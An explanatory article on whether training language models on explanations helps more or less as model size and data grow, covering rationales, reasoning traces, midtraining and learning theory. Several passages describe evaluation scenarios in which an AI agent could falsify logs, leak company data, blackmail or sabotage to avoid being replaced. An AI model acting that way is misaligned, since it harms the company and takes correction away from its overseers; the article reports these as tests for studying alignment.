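# How the benefit of training language models on explanations varies with model size and amount of data

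## What does it mean to train a model on explanations, and how is the benefit measured?

Training a language model on explanations means training it on text that gives the reason an answer or action is right. The simpler alternative is to train on demonstrations, which show only the desired answer or action. Researchers have used explanations to teach models mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and more recently values such as honesty. A person or another model has to write the explanations, and they make the training text longer. Whether the benefit justifies this may depend on the size of the model and the amount of training data.

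Developers already face this choice. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and try to explain any rules they impose. They do this partly because they expect good judgment and a few well-understood rules to carry over to new situations better than "unexplained constraints". Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related procedure, which trains Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about the desired traits and then on conversations that demonstrate them.

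Large training runs are expensive, and most of the work on such methods that outsiders can reproduce uses fairly small models and datasets, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). If explanations help a small model that trains on a thousand examples, a developer cannot tell from that result alone whether they would still help a model a hundred times larger that trains on a hundred thousand examples.

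### The stages of training

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Its parameters, or weights, are the strengths of the connections between these units, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Model size means the number of parameters. The smallest model fine-tuned in *Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024) has 60 million (60M), while the largest in the experiments of Baines and colleagues has 110 billion (110B), roughly 1,800 times as many.

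Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token over a very large collection of documents. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes this as the stage where the model acquires its general capabilities. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For an assistant, the dataset typically pairs requests with good responses, and training makes those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of imitating supplied text, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the reward may reflect human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, a check that the answer is correct.

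Midtraining sits between pretraining and these later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, usually longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. Work on values uses the term more narrowly. Baines and colleagues use "alignment midtraining" to mean training a base model on ordinary-looking documents, not formatted as conversations, that contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence later behaviour. They mix these documents in equal parts with general pretraining text, then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, and finally fine-tune it on examples of the task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) call much the same stage "synthetic document fine-tuning".

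### One lesson in four forms

In an invented example, a manager at a bottling plant asks an AI assistant to edit an inspection report to say that a boiler's pressure was 9 bar, which is within the permitted limit, when the gauge showed 12. The developer wants the assistant to decline, and can write training data to teach this in several ways.

| Form | Training text |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "I won't change that reading. I can help you report the fault and arrange a repair." |
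| Rationale before the action | "People who work near this boiler rely on the report to know whether it is safe, and a false figure would hide the danger from them. I won't change that reading. I can help you report the fault and arrange a repair." |
| Rationale after the action | "I won't change that reading. I can help you report the fault and arrange a repair. People who work near this boiler rely on the report to know whether it is safe, and a false figure would hide the danger from them." |
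| General document | "Inspection reports let people trust equipment they cannot check for themselves. An AI assistant should keep such records accurate even when an employer objects, because everyone who reads them later will act on what they say." |

A rationale is an explanation attached to one particular example, whereas a general document does not refer to a specific case. Value training is principle-based if it includes text that states and explains the principles behind the behaviour, and example-based if it uses demonstrations without explanations.

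Each form gives the model something different to predict. With *p* for the probability that the model assigns, fine-tuning on the three conversational forms pushes up these quantities:

- demonstration: *p*(action | request)
- rationale before the action: *p*(rationale | request) × *p*(action | request, rationale)
- rationale after the action: *p*(action | request) × *p*(rationale | request, action)

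The vertical bar means "given". In the bare demonstration, the model has to predict the refusal from the request alone. When the rationale comes first, the hard part is predicting the rationale from the request, and the refusal is then easy to predict because the rationale strongly implies it. Putting the rationale after the refusal leaves the prediction of the refusal unchanged and adds a second task, predicting the rationale. In the document, the model is trained on every token, and there is no request to respond to. The document describes what an assistant should do but gives the model no practice in doing it, so the link from principle to conduct has to come from later demonstrations or from whatever the model already does with descriptions of itself.

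The order of rationale and action also matters after training, because the model writes from left to right and every token depends on those before it. A model trained on examples that put the rationale before the action will tend to write a reason first when people use it, and its action then depends on that reason. This gives it room for intermediate steps, but a faulty step can spoil the action. A rationale in this position, written as steps that the model learns to produce itself, is called a reasoning trace, or "chain of thought". A rationale after the action cannot affect that action, and *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) points out that a model trained in this order need not write the rationale at all when in use. Like a document from midtraining, such a rationale can influence the model's actions only by changing its parameters during training.

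A model trained on reasoning traces differs from one trained on bare demonstrations both in its training text and in whether it reasons before answering. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, treat these as separate choices. Besides the two orders shown above, they use formats in which the same input appears in two training examples, once with the answer and once with the rationale. They can then score the same model both when it answers directly and when it reasons first.

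In reports on value training, "reasoning" can mean either a reasoning trace or an explanation addressed to the user. Kutasov and colleagues mean the explanation that the user sees, and they switch off the model's internal reasoning in the chat datasets where they compare responses with and without stated reasons. One of the comparison models in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is instead trained on conversations that include a reasoning trace.

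Rationales also differ in how much detail they give. Ballout and colleagues use puzzles made of nested operations on lists of numbers. One step might be to add 15, 27 and 1 to get 43, then keep the last digit, 3. Their short rationale records only the operation and its result, the medium one also includes the numbers and their total, and the long one describes the step in full sentences. Longer rationales take more effort to write, and Shi and colleagues warn that they can also outweigh the answer in training, which commonly averages the error over all tokens. If a refusal takes 10 tokens and the reason for it takes 90, then 90% of the tokens in that average belong to the reason. Shi and colleagues therefore average the error separately for each part and add the results.

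### The benefit as a function of size and data

Let *N* be the model size and *D* the amount of training data. The benefit of explanations is then

*B*(*N*, *D*) = score with explanations − score without explanations,

with both scores taken at the same *N* and the same *D*. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) supplies a simple template for measuring it: fine-tune a model to produce the rationale and the answer, fine-tune the same model with the same settings to produce the answer alone, and compare the two. If they scored 80% and 65%, the benefit would be 15 percentage points. A negative *B* means that explanations did harm. Many tests of values count failures, such as the share of cases in which a model takes a harmful action, and there the subtraction has to run the other way for a positive number to mean improvement.

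Researchers normally score only the model's answer or action. Ballout and colleagues, for example, have their models write out every step of a puzzle but score only the final answer. By the same standard, an assistant would fail if it explained very well why inspection reports matter and then changed the reading.

One experiment measures the benefit *B* at one model size *N* and one amount of data *D*. Training the same model on increasing amounts of data, with and without explanations, produces two learning curves, which plot performance against *D*. *B* is the vertical distance between the curves. The horizontal distance corresponds to the data-equivalence factor, which is how many times more examples the model needs without explanations to match its performance with them. Repeating the experiments at several model sizes shows how *B* changes with *N*.

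Unlike *N*, *D* has no single natural unit. It can count examples, tokens or distinct documents, and the choice can determine whether explanations appear to help. Suppose a refusal takes 20 tokens and a rationale adds 80. A thousand refusals with rationales then contain 100,000 response tokens, while a thousand without them contain 20,000. If researchers match the number of tokens instead, they compare the thousand explained refusals with 5,000 unexplained ones. Explanations could therefore do better when examples are matched and worse when tokens are matched, even if the underlying curves are the same.

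The discrepancy is often larger when documents are compared with conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used two datasets in favour of animals, with similar content, one written as documents and the other as question-and-answer pairs. Training on the documents used every token, 5.12 million in all. Training on the pairs used only the assistant's responses, which averaged 74 tokens and totalled about 0.19 million. The model therefore learned from about 27 times as much text when it was trained on the documents.

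Even for demonstrations, a token count can overstate how much of the text shows the assistant's behavior. Each demonstration used by Baines and colleagues is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, but the assistant's response makes up only about 2% of that, or 6 to 24 tokens. Their full set of 8,192 demonstrations therefore contains millions of tokens, of which at most about 200,000 are in the assistant's responses.

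Counting distinct documents also distinguishes repetition from variety. A model trained four times on 1,000 documents processes as many tokens as one trained once on 4,000 documents of the same length, but its training data contain a quarter as many ways of explaining the same point.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

*B* also depends on the test. A familiar test resembles the training data. For the assistant in the boiler example, it might be another manager asking for a lower reading on a crane. An unfamiliar test differs from the training data in ways that could plausibly change the behaviour. For example, the assistant might be working through a company's maintenance files on its own and find a log entry that it could alter to avoid being replaced. Unlike in the training data, nobody has asked it to falsify anything, and it could be replaced if it stays honest.

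Li and colleagues use a test much like this. They fine-tune the model on short conversations, each with a single request and response. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, with tools and a long record to read, and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Behaving well means accepting the replacement.

Unfamiliar tests matter here because demonstrations rarely show which lesson the developer intended. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model trains on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. These could equally reflect a general taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value at all. The boiler refusal is just as ambiguous, since the lesson could be to keep records accurate, never to edit boiler reports, or to turn down plant managers. Testing the model on a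 second boiler would not distinguish these lessons, because they all lead to the same refusal, but testing it on the maintenance files would. When the developer states the intended lesson in an explanation, only an unfamiliar test can show whether stating it changed what the model does.

Researchers can make part of a test unfamiliar by leaving some kinds of examples out of training. Ballout and colleagues train on puzzles of 50 to 100 tokens and test on puzzles of 100 to 200. Baines and colleagues invent a seven-clause charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. The midtraining documents cover all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples call for only five, so the other two test whether the model applies a rule it never had to use in fine-tuning.

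Whether a test is unfamiliar, however, depends on what the model was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues test whether a model will resort to blackmail or sabotage when it faces an ethical dilemma. One of their training sets contains scenarios that closely resemble the test. In another, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The test questions are the same for models trained on either set, but they are unfamiliar only to a model trained on the advice.

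## Why might the benefit depend on model size and on the number of examples?

With enough demonstrations, a model may learn what it would otherwise have learned from an explanation, so the benefit of explanations would shrink as data accumulate. But adding demonstrations may never settle which lesson the model should draw from them, and in that case the benefit would last. A larger model may make better use of an explanation or may need it less, so the benefit could grow or shrink with model size.

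### Three ways in which the curves can differ

Learning curves often follow, at least roughly, the formula

error = *E* + *a* × *D*^(−*b*)

Here *D* is the number of training examples, and the error is the share of test cases the model gets wrong. *E* is the floor, the error that remains however much data the model has. The number *a* sets the size of the rest of the error, and *b* sets how fast it falls as *D* grows. If *b* is 0.5, the rest of the error is proportional to 1/√*D*, so four times as many examples halve it.

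One possible reason for this shape is that some situations are much rarer than others. Suppose the *n*th most common situation occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*n*². Then *D* examples probably include about the √*D* most common situations, and the rest make up roughly 1/√*D* of future cases. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the general relation that frequencies proportional to 1/*n*^(1+*β*) lead to an exponent *b* of *β*/(1+*β*). But two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit does not show that rare situations are the cause.

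Now suppose that training with explanations gives the same error as training without them on ten times as many examples, so the data-equivalence factor, *k*, is 10. Suppose also that the floor stays at zero. The error is then 1/√*D* without explanations and 1/√(10*D*) with them. At 100 examples the errors are 0.100 and 0.032, a benefit of 6.8 percentage points. At 10,000 examples they are 0.010 and 0.003, a benefit of 0.7 points. In general, when the floors are equal and *k* is constant, the benefit is *a* × *D*^(−*b*) × (1 − *k*^(−*b*)). The factor (1 − *k*^(−*b*)) does not depend on *D*, so the benefit shrinks in proportion to the error above the floor.

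Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, found that a benefit of this kind shrank with more data when they extended a simulation from *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015). A simple classifier had to sort points into two classes from noisy labels. In one version it also learned from a teacher model that could see the noiseless score behind each label. With 200 examples, the classifier reached 95% accuracy with the teacher and 87% without. Accuracy without the teacher rose to 92% at 500 examples, 94% at 1,000 and 95% at 2,000, where the teacher no longer helped. At 200 examples, then, adding the teacher improved accuracy about as much as using very roughly ten times the data. The same comparison can't be made at 2,000 examples, because both classifiers had stopped improving.

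If explanations instead lower the floor, the error might be 0.10 + 1/√*D* without them and 0.02 + 1/√*D* with them. The benefit is then 8 percentage points at every *D*, but the data-equivalence factor grows with *D*. At 100 examples the factor is 25, because the model would need 2,500 unexplained examples to reach the same error of 0.12. Beyond about 156 explained examples the factor is infinite, because the error with explanations is below the floor without them.

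The error curves can also cross. Producing a rationale is an extra task, and a model that does it badly may get more answers wrong until it has trained on enough examples. If the error with explanations is 0.02 + 3/√*D*, and without them it is still 0.10 + 1/√*D*, explanations raise the error by 12 points at 100 examples, make no difference at 625 and lower it by 6 points at 10,000.

| Effect of explanations | Error without | Error with | Benefit at *D* = 100 | Benefit at *D* = 10,000 |
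|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth ten times the data, same floor | 1/√*D* | 1/√(10*D*) | 6.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Lower floor | 0.10 + 1/√*D* | 0.02 + 1/√*D* | 8 points | 8 points |
| Lower floor, slower start | 0.10 + 1/√*D* | 0.02 + 3/√*D* | −12 points | 6 points |

An experiment with 100 examples could hardly distinguish the first two rows, although their benefits differ more than tenfold at 10,000 examples. Extrapolating from a fitted formula is also risky. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews the literature and finds curves of many shapes, including some where performance gets worse with more data, and no formula that covers them all.

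Midtraining on explanatory documents could produce either of the first two patterns. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula to the results of fine-tuning a 2.8B model after different amounts of pretraining. In that formula, more pretraining reduces the part of the loss that more fine-tuning data would also reduce, but it doesn't change the loss that remains however much fine-tuning data is added. If explanatory documents worked like extra pretraining, their benefit would fade as the number of demonstrations grew. The benefit would last only if the documents supplied something that the demonstrations lack.

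### When the examples fit more than one principle

What the demonstrations lack may be a way to tell the intended principle from its rivals. Take two of the lessons that fit the boiler refusal: the principle *P*, "keep records accurate", and the rule *R*, "turn down plant managers". Suppose that the model acts on one or the other. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, says how the examples *x*₁, *x*₂, … should change the balance between them:

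log [*p*(*P* | examples) / *p*(*R* | examples)] = log [*p*(*P*) / *p*(*R*)] + Σ log [*p*(*x*ᵢ | *P*) / *p*(*x*ᵢ | *R*)]

The first term on the right is the log-odds before any examples (the prior log-odds). The sum adds one term for each example, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under *P* to its probability under *R*. A refusal that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so such refusals don't change the log-odds, however many there are.

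Suppose the odds for *P* start at 1 to 9, and an explanation changes them to 9 to 1. On the maintenance-file test, where no manager asks for anything, the model behaves well only if it acts on *P*, so it would behave well 10% of the time without the explanation and 90% of the time with it. This benefit of 80 percentage points would be the same after ten ambiguous refusals as after ten thousand, which is the pattern of a lowered floor. On a familiar test, such as another manager's request, the benefit would be zero from the start.

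A few unambiguous examples quickly shrink this benefit. Suppose a demonstration in which the assistant helps a plant manager with an honest report is 20 times as likely under *P* as under *R*. One such example moves the unexplained model's odds from 1:9 to 20:9, and a second to 400:9, or 98%. The explained model is then above 99.9%, so the benefit has fallen from 80 points to about 2. Examples can also outweigh an explanation. Two that each favour *R* by 20 to 1 would turn odds of 9:1 into 9:400, which is why experiments with conflicting examples are a hard test of explained principles. How long the benefit lasts therefore depends on how many examples distinguish between the principles. If only one demonstration in a thousand does, the benefit could look permanent at 500 examples and be almost gone at 2,000.

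Unlike in this calculation, examples in real training are rarely perfectly neutral. If each refusal were 0.1% more likely under *R*, ten thousand refusals would multiply the odds in favour of *R* by about 22,000, far more than the explanation contributed.

Evidence also seems to add up more slowly than the equation implies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) used the odds equation to predict how language models respond to examples in a prompt. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' behaviour on held-out data, but only in a version of the equation where *N* examples count as *N*^(1−*α*), with *α* between 0 and 1. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar discount and attributes it to correlation between observations. Demonstrations written by one model from one template are likely to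 be correlated too. *Belief or Circuitry?* also proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower odds. If this holds for values, a crude rule about managers could start with higher odds than a principle about who relies on records.

Both papers study prompting, which leaves the model's parameters fixed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and can overwrite what the model learned earlier, so ambiguous demonstrations could erode the effect of an explanation even though they provide no evidence against it. The calculation also assumes that training on an explanation shifts the odds, but a model could learn to recite the principle without connecting it to its own actions.

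### What learning theory predicts for explanations the model sees only in training

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem since 2009, when *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist) proposed learning with "privileged information", which the learner has during training but not in use. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a program that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or not. In training, each image comes with a pathologist's written report, but when the program is used during an operation, it has only the image. Midtraining documents and rationales placed after the action are privileged information in this sense.

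Their main result concerns how quickly error falls as the number of training examples, *D*, grows. If some rule available to the learner classifies every training example correctly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*D*. If none does, the excess error shrinks only as 1/√*D*. A bound that requires about 320 examples at the fast rate requires 100,000 at the slow one. Vapnik and Izmailov trace the difference to the number of unknowns. Their classifier, a support vector machine, draws a boundary between two classes. When no boundary fits perfectly, it must also estimate how far each example falls on the wrong side, so every new example adds an unknown. The fast rate would return if a teacher supplied these distances.

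As the number of examples grows, explanations can substitute for more data while improving the score less. If the bounds were actual learning curves, the data-equivalence factor would equal *D*, so 100 explained examples would match 10,000 unexplained ones, and 10,000 would match 100 million. But the benefit would fall from 9 points at 100 examples to 1 point at 10,000.

No real teacher knows these distances, however. A teacher can only offer descriptions from which the learner estimates them, and in standard situations that estimate converges at the slow rate. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, set out conditions for faster learning, but wrongly claimed that the combined capacity of the two sets of functions, one for the ordinary input and one for the privileged information, is the sum of their separate capacities. Sharoni and Sabato (2023),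 in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, constructed a case where each capacity is *d* and the combined capacity is 3*d*. They also proved that worst-case guarantees for this method can beat ordinary learning only if the capacity on the privileged side is similar to or smaller than that on the ordinary side. A single difficulty score for each example could meet that condition, but it is much less clear whether free-form rationales do.

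Methods that use privileged information also have a weak record in practice. Provodin and colleagues tried leading methods on four real datasets, from fields including online retail, healthcare and aeronautics, and none beat a model without privileged information. When they revisited earlier successes, they could close the gap by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. A gain after training on explanations may likewise come from the extra training, which is why a control arm with irrelevant text matters. Because these methods are much simpler than fine-tuning a language model on written reasons, their failure is more a reason to check what causes a gain than a reason to expect that explanations won't help.

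### What learning theory predicts for reasoning traces

The theory is more favourable for reasoning traces. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies an unknown rule that computes each next token from all the tokens before it. Applying the rule *T* times produces a trace of *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer. The paper compares a learner that sees only questions and answers with one that sees the full traces, and scores both only on the answer.

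The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule matching every possible assignment of yes and no. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for a given target error and ignoring constants, *d* × *T* examples are enough for a learner that sees only answers, where *T* is the number of steps used to produce each answer. They also proved that some sets of rules require that many. If the learner also sees the trace of those steps, about *d* × log *T* examples are enough. For *d* = 10 and *T* = 100, that is 1,000 examples without traces and about 46 with them. Traces can also make it computationally feasible to find a rule that fits the examples when it may not be feasible from answers alone.

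*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then showed that with traces the number of examples needed does not have to grow with *T*. Without traces, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to *T*, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of candidate rules. So traces may reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about *T* or hardly at all, and the length of the reasoning alone does not determine which. If the set of candidate rules is finite, the basic bound of Joshi and colleagues is the same with or without traces.

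Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, derived something close to a formal data-equivalence factor. Among the candidate rules that give wrong answers on more than a share *ε* of inputs, one is hardest to tell from the true rule. It agrees with the true rule on both trace and answer for a random input with probability *q*, so it fits all *m* training examples with probability *q*^*m*. The paper defines the "CoT information" as *I*(*ε*) = −log *q*, and shows that the number of examples needed to get the error down to *ε* is proportional to 1/*I*(*ε*) with traces and to 1/*ε* with answers alone. The ratio *I*(*ε*)/*ε* therefore measures how many answer-only examples one traced example is worth.

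For instance, a rule that gives wrong answers on just over 1% of inputs is exposed by about one answer in 100. If its trace differs from the true one on half of all inputs, *I* is 0.69 and each example with a trace is worth about 69 examples with only answers. If a rule errs on only 0.1% of inputs but its trace still differs half the time, the ratio is about 690. The ratio can therefore rise as the target error falls. A trace unrelated to how the answer is produced adds nothing to the value of the answer alone.

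These guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the correct rule is among the candidates and produces every trace exactly, and that the training and test questions come from the same distribution. The results therefore apply to tests that resemble the training data. They also have little relevance to a refusal that follows from its principle in a single step, because the benefit comes from revealing intermediate steps. The argument from ambiguous examples applies better to such refusals.

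The assumption about the correct rule matters most for small models. When it holds, *I*(*ε*) is at least *ε* and traces never raise the number of examples needed. Altabaa and colleagues show that when the candidates can match the answers but not the traces, choosing the rule that best fits both can fail completely, even though choosing by answers alone would succeed.

### Three hypotheses about model size

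One hypothesis is that larger models are better at understanding explanations and applying them to new cases. If so, the benefit should grow with model size, especially on unfamiliar tests and with general documents, where the model has to work out for itself what a principle implies.

Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Tell, don't show*. They fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers in which, for example, 80% of those from European countries were men. They added statements that nearly all teachers in one European country, absent from the profiles, were women. The statements multiplied the odds of a female teacher there by about 1.4 in a GPT-3 model with 0.4B parameters and by about 1.7 in one with 175B (log-odds shifts of 0.31 and 0.52). The log-odds shift was larger in Meta's Llama 2 models, but it fell from 1.46 at 7B to 0.99 at 13B. Overall, the effect grew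 little with size, even though the larger GPT-3 model had more than 400 times as many parameters as the smaller one. However, the statements asserted facts without giving reasons, and the models are now old.

The opposite hypothesis is that larger models can already infer the reason and so benefit less from the explanation. In the odds example, a small model went from 10% to 90% when it had the explanation. A large model trained on a lot of text about inspection reports might start at 80%, so an explanation that brought it to 90% would add only 10 points. The benefit should then shrink with size for familiar principles such as honesty, but not for rules that a model could not infer from other text, such as the clauses of the invented crew charter that Baines and colleagues used.

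A third hypothesis applies only to models that reason before they answer. Small models may lack the capacity to produce long reasoning without mistakes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies learners that must reproduce an entire reasoning trace, where one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong. A model that gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.99, independently, completes the trace correctly 61% of the time. A stronger model, with probability 0.999 per step, does so 95% of the time. If both would score 75% by answering directly, and any mistake spoils the answer, reasoning lowers the weaker model's accuracy by 14 points and raises the stronger model's by 20. The benefit should therefore be negative for small models and turn positive at some size, which should be larger for longer traces. More training examples might lower that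 size by making each step more reliable.

| Hypothesis | Predicted benefit as models grow | Where it should show most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models apply explanations better | Rises | General documents, unfamiliar tests |
| Larger models already infer the reason | Falls towards zero | Widely known principles; little or no fall for arbitrary rules |
| Small models cannot sustain long reasoning | Negative or near zero, then rises | Long traces before the answer; no such effect when the rationale follows the answer |

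More than one of these could be true. If small models cannot use explanations and large ones do well without them, the benefit would peak at some middle size. A comparison of two sizes could then show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which two the researchers picked.

The benefit can also shrink with model size because larger models need fewer examples to reach the same score. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much extra fine-tuning data a model would have needed to do as well without pretraining. It found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data, and that the amount of data it is worth depends on both model size and dataset size. After the same number of examples, a larger model may therefore be further along its learning curve, where more data raises the score less. Suppose a larger model learns as much from 100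 examples as a smaller model learns from 1,000, and explanations are worth ten times the data for both. At 100 examples, explanations then add 6.8 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. Judged by score alone, explanations seem to help the larger model less, although the data-equivalence factor is 10 for both.

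## Do small models gain less from reasoning traces than large ones?

The first tests put explanations in the prompt, and only large models benefited. Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave models a few example questions with answers, each followed by an explanation, and only large models did better with the explanations than without them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the reasoning before the answer. For most of their maths tests, the prompt held eight examples with worked steps, and the model then wrote its own steps for a new question. Accuracy rose only in models of about 100B parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

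A prompt with eight examples shows what a model can already do, whereas training can teach it to write the reasoning steps. Researchers have since found that models with far fewer than 100B parameters gain from reasoning traces if they train on them. In the list-arithmetic study by Ballout and colleagues, the smallest model that gained had only 60M parameters. Researchers still disagree about whether small models gain less than large ones and whether long traces harm small models.

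Most recent experiments on this question use distillation, in which one model, the teacher, writes the training text for another, the student. Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments arises because they compare the trained student with different baselines.

### Long traces compared with no further training

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the amount of data. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.5B to 14B parameters: five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and Google's Gemma 3 1B. All nine could already follow instructions and solve some maths problems. The training data came from a public collection of about 225,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Before answering, this model writes a long reasoning trace in which it checks its steps, goes back and tries other approaches. From this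 collection, they made six training sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 traces, with one correct trace per problem.

They then tested the models on competition problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. Each model answered every question four or eight times, and its score was the average accuracy across the three sets.

After 8,000 traces, accuracy had dropped across all three families. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma 3 1B lost about three quarters of its accuracy. More traces reversed the fall, and larger models needed fewer of them. The 14B model was well above its starting score at 16,000 traces and reached 66% at 32,000, when the 1.5B model had only just passed its starting score. Two of the smallest models were still below their starting scores after 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, against 14% before fine-tuning, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%,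 against 24%.

These comparisons show when training on long traces is better than no further training, whereas *B* compares it with training on the same problems with answers alone. Training on answers alone might also have lowered the scores. If 220,000 such answers had lowered the 0.5B model's score from 14% to 8%, for example, *B* would have been 3 points, even though the traces seem to do harm at that size.

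Luo and colleagues also changed the training settings with the amount of data. They used batches, the groups of examples processed before each parameter update, of 8 for the smallest training set and 128 for the largest, and went through the smallest set four times and the largest twice. The number of updates therefore stayed roughly constant, but each update in the largest run averaged the error over 16 times as many traces. Part of the early fall may come from many updates on small, noisy batches rather than from the shortage of traces. The comparison between model sizes is more reliable, because all nine models had the same settings at each amount of data.

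### Why long reasoning can lower accuracy

Luo and colleagues explain the fall in two steps. A small model first picks up the style of long reasoning, which makes its answers longer. Longer answers then give it more chances to make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate.

The first step has good support. Luo and colleagues used keywords such as "double-check" and a second language model as a judge to count the answers in which a model rechecked its own reasoning. In the Qwen models, the share of such answers rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

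To test the second step, they generated 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. Solving these requires only arithmetic and no choice of strategy, so a fall in accuracy would have to come from the calculation itself. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy gradually recovered with more traces.

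One of the expressions was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model solved it correctly in a few lines. After 8,000 traces, it wrote more than 5,000 tokens. It added 50 to 11,250 and got 11,290 instead of 11,300, which made its final answer 11,430. It went over the sum several times and made the same mistake each time. At one point it added 59, 71 and 60 first, which should have exposed the error, but then it got 11,250 + 190 wrong as well. After 64,000 traces, the model still wrote a long answer full of checks, but the steps were right.

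The fall therefore depends on the reliability of each step as well as on length, as in the earlier calculation with 50-step traces. The arithmetic test does not separate the two factors, because training on 8,000 traces could have both lengthened the answers and made individual steps less reliable.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can also help a small model in later training, even if it lowers the model's score at first. Luo and colleagues went on to train the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on about 8,000 maths problems. Models first fine-tuned on 8,000 traces still scored lower than models that had skipped the traces, but those first fine-tuned on 128,000 ended up scoring much higher. Even the 0.5B model did, although it had started reinforcement learning with a lower score than the version without traces.

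### Long traces compared with short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested which kind of trace suits which student model. They had different teacher models solve the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the first comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B wrote short ones. In the second, both teachers wrote ordinary worked solutions, but one had 72B parameters and the other 3B. For each pair of teachers, they kept only the problems that both had solved. They then fine-tuned ten students and averaged each student's scores on five maths tests.

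| Student | Long traces minus short traces | 72B teacher minus 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

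In both families, short traces worked better for students up to 3B, and long traces worked better from 7B or 8B upwards. The teachers used for the first column are the same size, so the difference comes mainly from the kind of trace. Because all the students trained on some form of reasoning, the table does not show whether training on reasoning is better than training on answers alone at any size.

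The evidence that small students do worse with long traces is stronger than the evidence for the largest gain, which was at 32B. The average gives equal weight to each test, although MATH has 5,000 questions, AMC 40 and AIME 30. With long traces, the 1.5B student scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school word problems. AMC and AIME account for 10.5 points of the 32B student's average gain of 13.7. That student gained only 2.4 points on MATH, where its score was already 82%. Li and colleagues also trained their largest students with a different method, LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This change could explain part of the jump at 32B.

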